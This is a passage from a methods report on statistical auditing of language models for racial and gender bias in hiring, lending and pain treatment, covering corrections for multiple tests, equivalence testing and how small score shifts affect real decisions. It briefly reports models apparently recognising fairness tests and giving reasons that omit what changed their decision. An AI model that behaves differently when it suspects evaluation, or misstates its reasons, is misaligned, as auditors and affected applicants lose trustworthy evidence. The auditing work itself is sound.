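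When the number of cases is fixed, an audit becomes less sensitive as it tests more concepts. In one test, Arcuschin and colleagues tried 281 concepts on Gemma 2 9B, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.00018. The model approved loans for women 2.2 percentage points more often (p = 0.003) and for African-American applicants 1.8 points more often (p = 0.002). Neither result met the threshold, and the researchers report no significant demographic bias. If they had planned only those two tests, the threshold would have been 0.025 and both results would have met it. They count one result as significant, for a financial ratio, but its listed p-value of 0.001 is also above their threshold.

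Bonferroni is the simplest correction for multiple tests. Holm's method also keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, and it detects at least as many effects, and sometimes more. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, the analyst compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and continues until one fails.

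The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. With *m* tests, the analyst finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and flags the results with the *k* smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive correlation.

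Consider ten constructed p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.019, 0.04, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Method | What it limits | Results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | False alarms in each single test | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false alarms among flagged results | 5 |
| Holm | Probability of any false alarm | 3 |
| Bonferroni | Probability of any false alarm | 2 |

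Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is small when an audit tests many concepts and flags few. For GPT-4.1 in hiring, 76 concepts passed the first filter and the audit reported six. Bonferroni sets the threshold for all 76 at 0.00066. After six results had passed, Holm would relax it only to 0.00071. Benjamini–Hochberg would relax it much further, to 0.0046 for the seventh-smallest p-value.

For a search through dozens of candidate concepts, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice, because researchers can retest the candidates and a few false ones do little harm. Its threshold is also looser, so the effects that pass it are exaggerated less. Bonferroni or Holm makes more sense when each flagged result amounts to an accusation, for example if a regulator will act on it. An auditor who cares only about race and gender should name those two comparisons in advance, to avoid having to correct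 for dozens of others.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used Holm's correction in a much larger set of comparisons. They asked 37 models to fill in a workplace questionnaire as particular Lithuanian employees, then changed the employee's gender, role or education. Their headline results use 100 employees. With 100 people, a single paired test can detect a shift of 0.28 standard deviations of the paired differences (2.80/√100). Testing every combination of model, changed attribute and questionnaire subscale would require 37 × 3 × 12, or 1,332, tests. Under Holm's strictest threshold, the smallest detectable shift would then rise to 0.50. Tripling the number of people would bring it back to about 0.28.

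Changing the employee's gender moved the answers by 0.06 standard deviations, while changing their role moved them by 0.49. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.28, because they are measured in standard deviations of human answers. If a model's answers hardly vary when the gender changes, the paired differences have a small standard deviation, so the audit can detect a very small shift.

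### What other audits have measured

Early audits of language models often found that a simple instruction removed most of the bias. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested this with short, model-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. The scenarios stated race and gender outright or signalled them through names and pronouns. Telling the model that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision effectively reduced bias.

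Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this success depended on the scenarios being bare. They asked models to decide whether to interview candidates based on 111 real IT résumés, always with one of four anti-bias instructions. In the simple setting, racial gaps were below 2 points in all four open models they tested. Karvonen and Marks then added details about a real employer, such as its name, location and company culture. With a description of Meta, the gap for one version of the Mistral model grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

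The size of the gap also depended on details unrelated to race. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. When the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap returned. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone. So an audit measures the effect in one setting, and a different prompt can change it by more than the whole effect that most audits report.

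According to Karvonen and Marks, a large 2025 study by An and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* found mild race and gender biases of 1% to 2%. The study included job descriptions and locations but no details of company culture.

The table below puts these results next to those of audits that appeared in earlier sections.

| Audit | Outcome and sample | Reported difference | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
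| Arcuschin and colleagues | Yes or no; 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept | 1.5 to 6.0 points, significant results only | Women and minorities |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no; 111 résumés | Under 2 points in simple settings, up to 12 in realistic ones | Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no; 24,024 pairs from about 6,000 job postings | Up to 3.0 points | White names in some models, Black names in others |
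| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings from 1 to 5; 36 profiles, 40 names | 0.047 rating points | Black names |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Questionnaire answers; 37 models | 0.06 human standard deviations for gender | Not a choice between candidates |

Of the three yes-or-no audits, only the one by Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect effects of 1 to 3 points reliably. Its minimum detectable effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo was at most 0.9 points. Gao and colleagues reported the gap for every model, whether or not it was significant, so the published effects were not selected for significance. The largest of the fourteen estimates will still be too high, but only slightly, because the standard errors are a few tenths of a point.

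Arcuschin and colleagues could reliably detect effects of 3 percentage points only where few decisions flipped. With 1,600 pairs and a significance threshold of 0.001, the minimum detectable effect is 3.3 points when the decision flips in 10% of pairs and 4.6 points when it flips in 20%.

The audit by Karvonen and Marks is better suited to detecting larger effects, because it has only 111 résumés. If the effect of race varied between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, the audit could not reliably detect an average effect below 2.7 points, however many prompts it generated from the same résumés. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the limit would be 5.3 points.

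The reported gaps of 6 to 12 points are mostly well above those limits, and they favoured the same groups in every model where a gap appeared. Removing the names and signalling race through membership of a college's alumni network also produced a gap in the same direction. The direction is therefore fairly secure for these résumés.

The maximum of 12 points deserves more caution because it is the largest of many combinations of model and setting. Picking the largest estimate exaggerates the effect, just as picking only the significant estimates does. If ten combinations shared the same true gap, and each estimate had a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest would be 2.3 points too high on average. The range of 6 to 9 points across all three commercial models in one setting better summarizes what Karvonen and Marks found.

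## When an audit finds no difference, what has it shown?

A non-significant result means only that an audit could not rule out a difference of zero. To support the claim that a model treats two groups alike, an audit has to rule out every difference large enough to matter. Two audits from 2026 tried to do this, and neither found a demographic difference that remained significant after it corrected for all its tests. They could exclude all but small effects on some outcomes, but they could not exclude gaps of more than 10 percentage points on others, such as whether to offer a patient an opioid.

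### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

The constructed audit of 200 pairs above found a difference of 3 points, with a p-value of 0.27. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, so the data are consistent with both no difference and an 8-point advantage for name A. The sample is too small to support a finding of "no bias".

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the conclusion rested only on a non-significant result.

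An audit can show that a difference is smaller than a stated size, but not that it is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width. Ideally, the stated size is the smallest effect of interest, a threshold the auditor sets in advance, with stated reasons why any smaller difference doesn't matter.

### The equivalence test, step by step

An equivalence test checks whether the true difference lies inside a margin around zero, such as 2 points in either direction. Whereas an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, an equivalence test starts by assuming a difference at least as large as the margin. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes the aim as finding out whether the observed effect is surprisingly small under that assumption.

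The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, because a difference could exceed the margin in either direction. Suppose an audit has 2,000 pairs, of which 300 are discordant, and they split 153 to 147. The estimated difference is 0.3 points and its standard error is 0.866 points. With a margin of 2 points, the two test statistics are

$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{0.3 + 2}{0.866} = 2.66 \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{0.3 - 2}{0.866} = -1.96$$

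If the true difference were −2 points, an estimate of 0.3 or higher would occur about 0.4% of the time. If it were +2 points, an estimate of 0.3 or lower would occur about 2.5% of the time. Both probabilities are below 5%, so the auditor can conclude that the difference lies between −2 and 2 points. With a margin of 1 point, an estimate of 0.3 or lower would occur 21% of the time if the true difference were +1 point, so the auditor could not rule out a 1-point difference.

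A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, because both tests are significant whenever the whole interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7 points. It is a 90% interval instead of a 95% one because each one-sided test uses a 5% threshold at its own end. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because claiming equivalence requires both to be significant. The bound is the end of the interval further from zero, here 1.7 points, and the audit would pass with any margin wider than that.

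Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary test gives four possible results. The table shows them for a margin of 2 points, using this example and three from earlier.

| Pairs | Discordant pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 153 to 147 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | 15,300 to 14,700 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
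| 2,000 | 180 to 120 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | No |
| 200 | 18 to 12 | 3.0 | −1.5 to 7.5 | No | No |

In the second row, the difference is real but too small to matter by the auditor's standard. The result in the last row is inconclusive, and only more data can resolve it.

If the true difference is zero, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is about

$$n \approx (1.645 + 1.28)^2 \, \frac{\psi}{M^2} \approx 8.56 \, \frac{\psi}{M^2}$$

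where ψ is the discordance rate and *M* is the margin. This is only 9% more than an ordinary test needs to detect a difference of size *M*. At a discordance rate of 10%, a margin of 1 point takes about 8,600 independent pairs. But if the true difference is half a point, the audit needs about 24,700. Lakens's textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, therefore warns against planning for a true effect of zero when there is good reason to expect a small one.

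### 40,726 requests and no significant contrast

In FairFund-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Martin Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals for charitable aid one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this pattern also appears in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates.

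They planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each domain and for each type of answer. None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

That doesn't make all 36 effects zero. Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074). On its own, the lending result would have a p-value of about 0.002, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014 to pass the correction, unless several others are also very small. A slight rating advantage for Black names is therefore plausible, and Vohra and Ravikiran describe the hiring result as not meeting the correction threshold "rather than as zero".

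Their equivalence tests limit how large the advantage could be. For ratings, they used a margin of 0.090 points, the advantage for Black applicants that Lukk had published. The 90% interval for hiring ends at 0.084, so the test excludes an advantage of the published size (p = 0.029). But a standard error 14% larger would have changed the result. The true uncertainty may well be that much larger, since the audit used only 12 applications per domain and its standard errors leave out run-to-run variation. In lending and triage, the published intervals imply bounds of about 0.07 and 0.02, which are further inside the margin.

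For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in Lukk's study. The first 150 sets of four hiring candidates gave an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, far too wide to fit within that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 sets, which narrowed the 90% interval to about −0.036 to 0.052. Adding data after seeing the first result can bias a test, but the 600 new sets alone would also have passed. A larger problem is that Lukk's penalty was for Asian names, while the bound of 0.052 is for Black names.

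The audit could not exclude a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or triage. The standard errors were 0.047 positions in lending and 0.083 in triage, so even an estimate of zero would have had a bound of 0.077 in lending and 0.137 in triage, both above 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran say that they exclude a ranking penalty only in hiring.

They are less careful with two secondary results. They write that having models answer through function calls, the way software often uses them, changes nothing. But the hiring gap in that test was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it could be as large as most of the effects other audits report. They also reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning switched on, and the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009. They suggest that reasoning weakens the effect, although they label the test exploratory. The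 drop is about 1.3 standard errors if the two runs are independent, so it could easily be chance.

### Planting a disparity to test the analysis

An auditor can check that a null result doesn't come from a faulty analysis by adding a known disparity to the data and trying to recover it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
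|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted sizes, so the analysis does respond to disparities. But the intervals for the two smallest planted sizes include zero, and the published penalty of 0.067 lies between those sizes. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that recovery is reliable only for disparities of 0.25 or more. Each size was also tested only once, which is a weak check. Planting the same disparity in hundreds of resampled datasets would measure the statistical power of the analysis.

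Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the analysis but not the prompts. If a model infers little from names, the audit will find no effect of names even though the analysis recovers the planted disparity. This is a real possibility because GPT-5.2 usually failed to identify Black users from their names in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

To test the whole procedure, Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. They found a rating advantage of 0.193 points and a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions, both in the published direction. But both intervals include zero, and if there were no real effect, both estimates would still have the expected sign about a quarter of the time. The rerun therefore adds little evidence that their method can detect the effects they were looking for.

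### List position and mismatched applications

The order of candidates in a prompt can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates gained 0.11 positions when listed first, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. If an audit always listed the White candidate first, this would look like a racial effect larger than the published penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the candidates to avoid this, so each race appeared equally often in each position and with each quality of application.

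The paper concludes that the position effect is comparable to any demographic effect it measured. The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic contrast in rankings. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more. However, 0.049 is probably too high, because it is the largest of twelve noisy estimates.

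A mistake in a side experiment produced a much larger false effect. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions in two ways and reran the ratings with only some combinations of names and applications. Under the first rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. The estimated gap was −0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. The rewording seemed to have turned a slight advantage for Black names into a large penalty.

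In fact, the two groups had different applications, because the schedule for assigning names repeated in step with the list of applications, so each application received only certain names. The applications that got Black names had already averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those that got White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the gap fell to −0.01. A new run with a balanced schedule gave a gap of +0.01.

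An imbalance in the other direction could have hidden a real penalty and produced a convincing null result. An equivalence test would not catch this, because it accounts only for chance. An auditor who uses only part of a fully crossed design should therefore check that each group's applications have the same average rating when the names are left out or balanced.

### 1,386 comparisons of pain treatment

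The second audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with one reasoning setting. The researchers stated each patient's race and sex or signalled them with a name, then compared the results for seven groups with those for White men. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a dataset that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, decided whether to offer an opioid, and chose a low or high dose.

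None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Almost half of them, 672, used a separate set of six cases, which is too few for any result to remain significant after correction. Including them made the threshold about twice as strict for the other 714, but this didn't affect the outcome. The smallest p-value was about 0.0007, and even with only 714 comparisons it would have had to be about ten times smaller to meet the threshold on its own.

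The researchers also corrected for only seven comparisons at a time, within each configuration, set of cases, type of cue and outcome. Six differences were then significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men (interval 4 to 18 points). This is weak evidence because it comes from a search through 1,386 comparisons, but anyone planning to use that model for such decisions would have good reason to test it again.

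The researchers ran equivalence tests with several margins. The table shows how many of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons for each outcome passed.

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pain severity | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain severity | 0.5 points | 238 |
| Pain severity | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
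| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 |

Every severity comparison passed with a margin of 0.253 points, but the opioid decisions needed a margin of about 16 percentage points. The six extra cases alone could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid.

Ruling out smaller differences in the opioid decisions would take many more cases. The DeepSeek comparison had a standard error of about 3.5 points with 50 cases. With the same variability, and even if the true difference were zero, showing equivalence with 80% power would take about 210 cases for a margin of 5 points and about 1,300 for a margin of 2 points.

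### When the task leaves no room for a difference

An audit can also find no difference because the task gives bias no chance to appear. In a pilot for the pain-management audit, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it 83% and 61% of the time. The differences between groups were almost exactly zero because the models had barely assessed the patients. The researchers removed the self-ratings before the main study.

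In the main study, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave every patient the same severity rating within each of the six extra cases. The researchers call this null result uninformative. On the Q-Pain cases, 9 of 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another group to receive more. Offering an opioid was also the correct answer in every Q-Pain case, so the cases can't be used to test whether a model withholds opioids from patients who shouldn't receive them.

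Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank sets of four candidates. In some sets, all four had the same application under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties aren't specific to race. When the researchers asked what the requests were for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as tests of fairness or bias. The models may have recognized the test, or they may just have followed an instruction that allowed equal ranks for equal candidates. The researchers therefore relied on sets in which the applications varied in quality. The models described only 2% of those sets as fairness tests.

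The yes-or-no hiring decisions appear to give the strongest null result, but we can learn little from it about borderline applicants, for whom a small bias would matter most. Black names received 0.2 percentage points fewer acceptances than White names, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Each group had about 600 decisions, so that gap amounts to about one decision, and a single changed decision would also produce the standard error of 0.167 points. Almost every application seems to have been a clear yes or a clear no for each model, so the audit shows only that names didn't change decisions about these 12 applications.

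### Were the margins small enough?

An equivalence test is only as meaningful as its margin. Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes several ways to justify one: weighing costs and benefits, asking people how large a change has to be before they notice it, or using the results of an earlier study. When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect, but adds that a test with this margin can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. This approach also doesn't suit audits of language models, because the margin would depend on how many prompts the auditor paid for.

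Vohra and Ravikiran took these margins from an earlier study's published effects and fixed them before running the extra tests. This is a reasonable way to check whether a published finding extends to new domains. But an effect smaller than 0.090 rating points can still matter in hiring, because that number comes from charitable aid and is unrelated to what a rating leads to in hiring. Published effects also tend to be exaggerated, and a margin based on an exaggerated effect makes the test too easy to pass.

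The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed a stricter rule for replications, called "small telescopes". It sets the margin at the effect the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.5 times the original standard error. If Lukk's estimate of 0.090 was statistically significant, its standard error was at most 0.046, so the margin would be at most 0.070. The hiring ratings, with a bound of 0.084, would fail.

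The researchers chose the pain-management audit's one-point margin by halving the smallest change they considered clinically important, about two points on the 0-to-10 scale. Researchers usually estimate the smallest important change by comparing changes in pain ratings with a separate judgement of whether the patient improved. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* (2001) did this with data on 2,724 participants in ten studies.

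The researchers call the margin generous because the two-point threshold describes changes within individual patients with chronic pain, while the audit compares average ratings between groups. *Interpreting the clinical importance of group differences in chronic pain clinical trials* (2009) warns that people often confuse the importance of a change in one patient with the importance of a difference between groups. A one-point average gap could mean that a model rates half of all Black patients two points too low, a clinically important error for each of them. One point is also about the standard deviation of the first four models' severity ratings across six very different cases, including a migraine and a broken thigh bone.

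The quarter-point result is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the original margin. Even so, an average quarter-point gap could mean that one patient in eight gets a rating two points too low. Counting how often the paired ratings differ by two points or more would show whether this happens.

The researchers give no reason for choosing a margin of 10 percentage points for the opioid decisions. That margin is wider than nearly all the effects on yes-or-no decisions that other recent audits have reported, so a precise enough test would classify almost all of them as equivalent to zero.

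## When does a shift of a few points change real decisions?

A shift in a model's scores changes a decision only if it moves someone across a cutoff that the decision-maker uses. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, hiring ratings were 0.04 standard deviations higher for Black names than for White names. With a shift of that size, the less favoured group loses about 3% of its acceptances if half of all applicants pass, and about 8% if only one in twenty does. The shift has no effect if no applicant is close to the cutoff or if the recruiter ignores the score. Later decisions about the same person can increase the loss or undo it.

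### From scores to acceptances

Suppose a company interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and a certain name lowers an applicant's score by half a point. The name changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 70.5. Anyone lower fails under either name, and anyone higher passes under either name. So for a small shift δ and a cut-off *c*,

$$\text{change in pass rate} \approx \delta \times f(c)$$

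where *f*(*c*) is the density of scores at the cut-off, meaning the share of applicants per point of score. If 4% of applicants fall within each point around 70, the half-point shift lowers the pass rate by 2 percentage points.

If scores follow a normal distribution and δ is in standard deviations, *f*(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. When the cut-off is at the centre, half of applicants pass and the height is 0.399, so a downward shift of 0.04 standard deviations lowers the pass rate by 1.6 points, to 48.4%. When 5% pass, the height is 0.103, and the same shift lowers the pass rate by 0.4 points, to 4.6%.

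| Pass rate without the shift | Pass rate with it | Points lost | Share of acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.3% | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 48.4% | 1.6 | 3% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 1.1 | 5% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.4 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As the cut-off rises above the middle, the shift lowers the acceptance rate by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion, because the share of applicants who pass falls faster than the share near the cut-off. In the first row, acceptances barely change, but rejections rise from 10% to 10.7%, a relative increase of 7%.

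An audit at one pass rate can therefore be a poor guide to what happens at another. In the constructed audit of 2,000 pairs, the acceptance rates of 59% and 56% correspond to a shift of about 0.077 standard deviations. If the company raised its cut-off so that only 5% passed under the favoured name, the same shift would leave 4.3% passing under the other, a relative loss of 15%. The shift may also change with the cut-off. Karvonen and Marks saw a gap return when they told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, so it is safer to audit at the cut-off the company actually uses.

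The formula also assumes that changing the name shifts every score by the same amount. If it doesn't, only the average shift among applicants near the cut-off matters. An auditor who has real scores can count how many applicants cross the cut-off when the name changes, without assuming a bell curve.

### When the same shift changes nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran collected ratings and yes-or-no decisions on the same hiring applications, so their data can test the formula. The models accepted 56% of applications. At that rate, a rating advantage of 0.04 standard deviations should give applications with Black names about 1.6 more acceptances per 100. They received slightly fewer, and the 95% interval excludes the predicted gain.

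This is probably because hardly any of the 12 hiring applications were borderline, so the density at the cut-off was close to zero. The models also answered the yes-or-no question in a separate prompt, so they may not have applied a cut-off to the ratings they had given.

On a coarse rating scale from 1 to 5, a company can set its cut-off at 2, 3, 4 or 5. An applicant who moves up by one point crosses exactly one of these, so the changes in pass rate at the four cut-offs add up to the average shift in rating. The hiring advantage for Black names was 0.047 rating points, so the four changes sum to 4.7 percentage points, an average of about 1.2 points per cut-off. But they needn't be equal. A company that interviews everyone rated 4 or above would see the full 4.7-point difference if every applicant who moved went from 3 to 4, and no difference if they all went from 2 to 3.

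Ties weaken the effect further. Suppose nobody is rated 5, 30 applicants are rated 4, and the company picks ten of those 30 at random to interview. Moving from 3 to 4 then raises an applicant's chance of an interview from zero to one in three.

### When a person has the last word

A recruiter or loan officer often sees the model's recommendation and then decides. How much of the model's bias reaches the final decision depends on how much the recommendation changes what that person does. Let $g_{yes}$ be the probability that the reviewer accepts an applicant whom the model recommends, and $g_{no}$ the probability that the reviewer accepts the same applicant when the model doesn't. Then

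$$\text{final difference} = \text{model's difference} \times (g_{yes} - g_{no})$$

A 3-point difference in a model's recommendations carries over fully to the final decisions if the reviewer always follows the model, and not at all if the reviewer ignores it. If the reviewer approves 90% of the cases the model recommends approving and 10% of the others, 2.4 of the 3 points remain.

People seem to follow biased AI recommendations closely. In the hiring experiment described in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025), participants' choices matched the AI's picks around 90% of the time even when its bias was severe. The researchers concluded that even people who can recognize the bias don't fully correct for it. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, meant to detect subconscious bias.

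The experiment probably understates how closely reviewers would follow a model whose bias is only a few points. Someone who reads 100 recommendations can notice that nearly all of them favour one group, but not that three would have changed under other names. On the other hand, the 90% agreement rate overstates the model's influence, because participants would have made some of the same choices without any recommendation. To measure $g_{yes} - g_{no}$, researchers need to compare decisions on the same applicant when the model recommends acceptance and when it recommends rejection.

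Reading the model's reasons may not help either. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same loan application twice, with one sentence about the applicant's religion changed. One response described the debt-to-income ratio as too large a concern to overcome, and the other described it as a concern that good credit outweighed. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, so a loan officer would usually have seen an ordinary financial argument.

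It also matters which cases people review. By one estimate, 21% of companies in 2024 rejected applicants without human review. If a recruiter sees only the applicants a model accepts, and rejects half of each group, acceptance rates of 59% and 56% become 29.5% and 28%. The gap in points halves, but the ratio between the groups stays the same, and the recruiter never sees the applicants the model wrongly rejected. Independent review of borderline cases would help much more, because a name is likely to change the model's answer in those cases.

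### Several stages in a row

Hiring often involves several decisions, such as a résumé screen, a test and an interview. Suppose that a candidate passes each of three stages 59% of the time under name A and 56% of the time under name B. The ratio is 0.949 at each stage. If the stages act independently, the ratios multiply:

$$0.949^3 \approx 0.855$$

Under name A, 20.5% of candidates pass all three stages, compared with 17.6% under name B. The relative disadvantage has grown from 5% to about 14%, while the gap in percentage points is still about 3. (Two more stages like these would take the ratio below four-fifths, a common rule of thumb in American employment law.)

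The multiplication requires that name B lowers the chance of passing by the same proportion at every stage, even among people who passed the earlier ones. This can fail in several ways, most obviously if the later stages have no bias. The ratio then stays near 0.949. It may even rise, because the name B candidates who passed a biased screen had to be slightly stronger on average, and a fair interviewer would pass them slightly more often.

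The stages could also share one score, with the company raising the cut-off each time. A candidate who clears the last cut-off has then cleared them all, so the three stages have the same effect as the last one alone. If 20.5% of candidates pass under name A, the normal-curve calculation gives 18.4% under name B, a ratio of 0.90. Running the same model three times on the same résumé therefore widens the gap less than using three separate evaluators with the same bias. A later stage could also amplify the bias, for example if an interviewer sees the model's score and reads the candidate's answers less generously because of it.

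The employer can't tell these possibilities apart by auditing only the first stage. It would have to follow applicants through to the final offer and compare the groups at each step.

### One model, many employers or lenders

Now suppose that each applicant applies to ten lenders, and each lender approves 59% of applicants under name A and 56% under name B. If the ten decisions are independent, almost everyone gets a loan under either name. All ten lenders would reject only about 1 in 7,500 applicants under name A and about 1 in 3,700 under name B.

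If all ten lenders use the same model, cut-off and application file, and the model always gives the same answer, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all ten. Then 41% of applicants can't get a loan from any of them under name A, and 44% can't under name B. The average number of approvals is still 5.9 out of 10 under name A and 5.6 under name B, but the shared model concentrates the loss on about 30 applicants in every 1,000, who are rejected by every lender.

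*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern "outcome homogenization": the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In its experiments, systems that shared training data produced more homogenization, which was generally greater for individuals than for demographic groups.

A shared model doesn't always widen the gap between groups, though. If 20 employers each accept 5% of applicants under one name and 4.6% under the other, and they decide independently, 64% of people get at least one offer under the first name and 61% under the second, a gap of about 3 points. If the employers all use the same perfectly consistent model, only 5% and 4.6% get an offer, so the gap is 0.4 points. Most people in both groups are worse off, because about 95% of applicants now get no offer.

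Real markets lie somewhere between these extremes. Lenders set different cut-offs, combine the model with their own data and write different prompts. The instability that makes audits harder can also help borderline applicants, since a second lender may approve someone the first rejected simply because the model answered differently. Running the model at temperature 0 would make this much less likely.

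### Simulated careers

Some researchers argue that small disadvantages also accumulate over a career. Valian (2005) argued in *Beyond Gender Schemas* that people slightly overrate men and underrate women at work, and that these barely visible disparities build up. Much of the numerical support for this idea comes from simulations.

The best-known example is *Male–Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996). It models a company that starts with equal numbers of men and women across eight levels, from 500 people at the bottom to 10 at the top. Employees leave at random, and the company fills each vacancy by promoting the person with the best evaluation from the level below. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when gender explained 1% of the variance in evaluations, and 29% when it explained 5%.

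One percent of the variance sounds smaller than it is. If *r*² is the share of variance that gender explains, and the two groups are equally large, the gap between them in standard deviations is

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

An *r*² of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, five times the hiring shift that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. Their shift of 0.04 standard deviations would explain only 0.04% of the variance.

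Much of the imbalance could also arise without any accumulation. If the simulated company ranked all 1,425 employees once and chose the top 10 as leaders, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would leave women with about 36% of the top jobs, because such a strict cutoff magnifies a small difference. A gap of 0.04 would leave them with about 47%.

In *Bias in context* (2022), Hardy, Tey and colleagues, including Martell, estimated the effect of bias across a wide range of hiring scenarios and concluded that small biases have big consequences. This is plausible for a bias of 0.2 standard deviations. In a single decision where 5% of the favoured group pass, only 3.3% of the other group would pass, 35% fewer than without the bias. A bias of 0.04 would reduce their pass rate by 8%.

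Another 2022 simulation used the same eight levels but replaced the general bias with six specific ones. Employees worked on projects that succeeded or failed at random, and the company promoted those with the most credit. Women received slightly less credit for a success and lost slightly more for a failure, both alone and in mixed teams. They also needed 20% more successes to qualify for the most important projects, and one in ten lost credit for complaining about unfair treatment. Men and women each held half of the jobs at every level when there was no bias, but men held 84% of the top jobs when all six biases were present.

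The biases that acted most often did the most damage, even though each instance was tiny. An average project adds or subtracts 10 credits, and a woman ends up with about 0.3 credits less than a man either way. That is only 0.03 standard deviations per project, slightly less than the shift in the hiring audit. But employees complete 24 projects between promotions. Over those projects, the gap in credits grows 24 times larger, while the standard deviation grows only √24, or about 4.9, times larger because random successes and failures partly cancel. By the first promotion, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, before counting the other biases.

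This growth depends on the assumption that projects succeed at random. Suppose instead that a share *q* of the variation between people is stable, because some of them consistently do better work. After *n* evaluations that each carry a bias of δ standard deviations, the gap in total scores is

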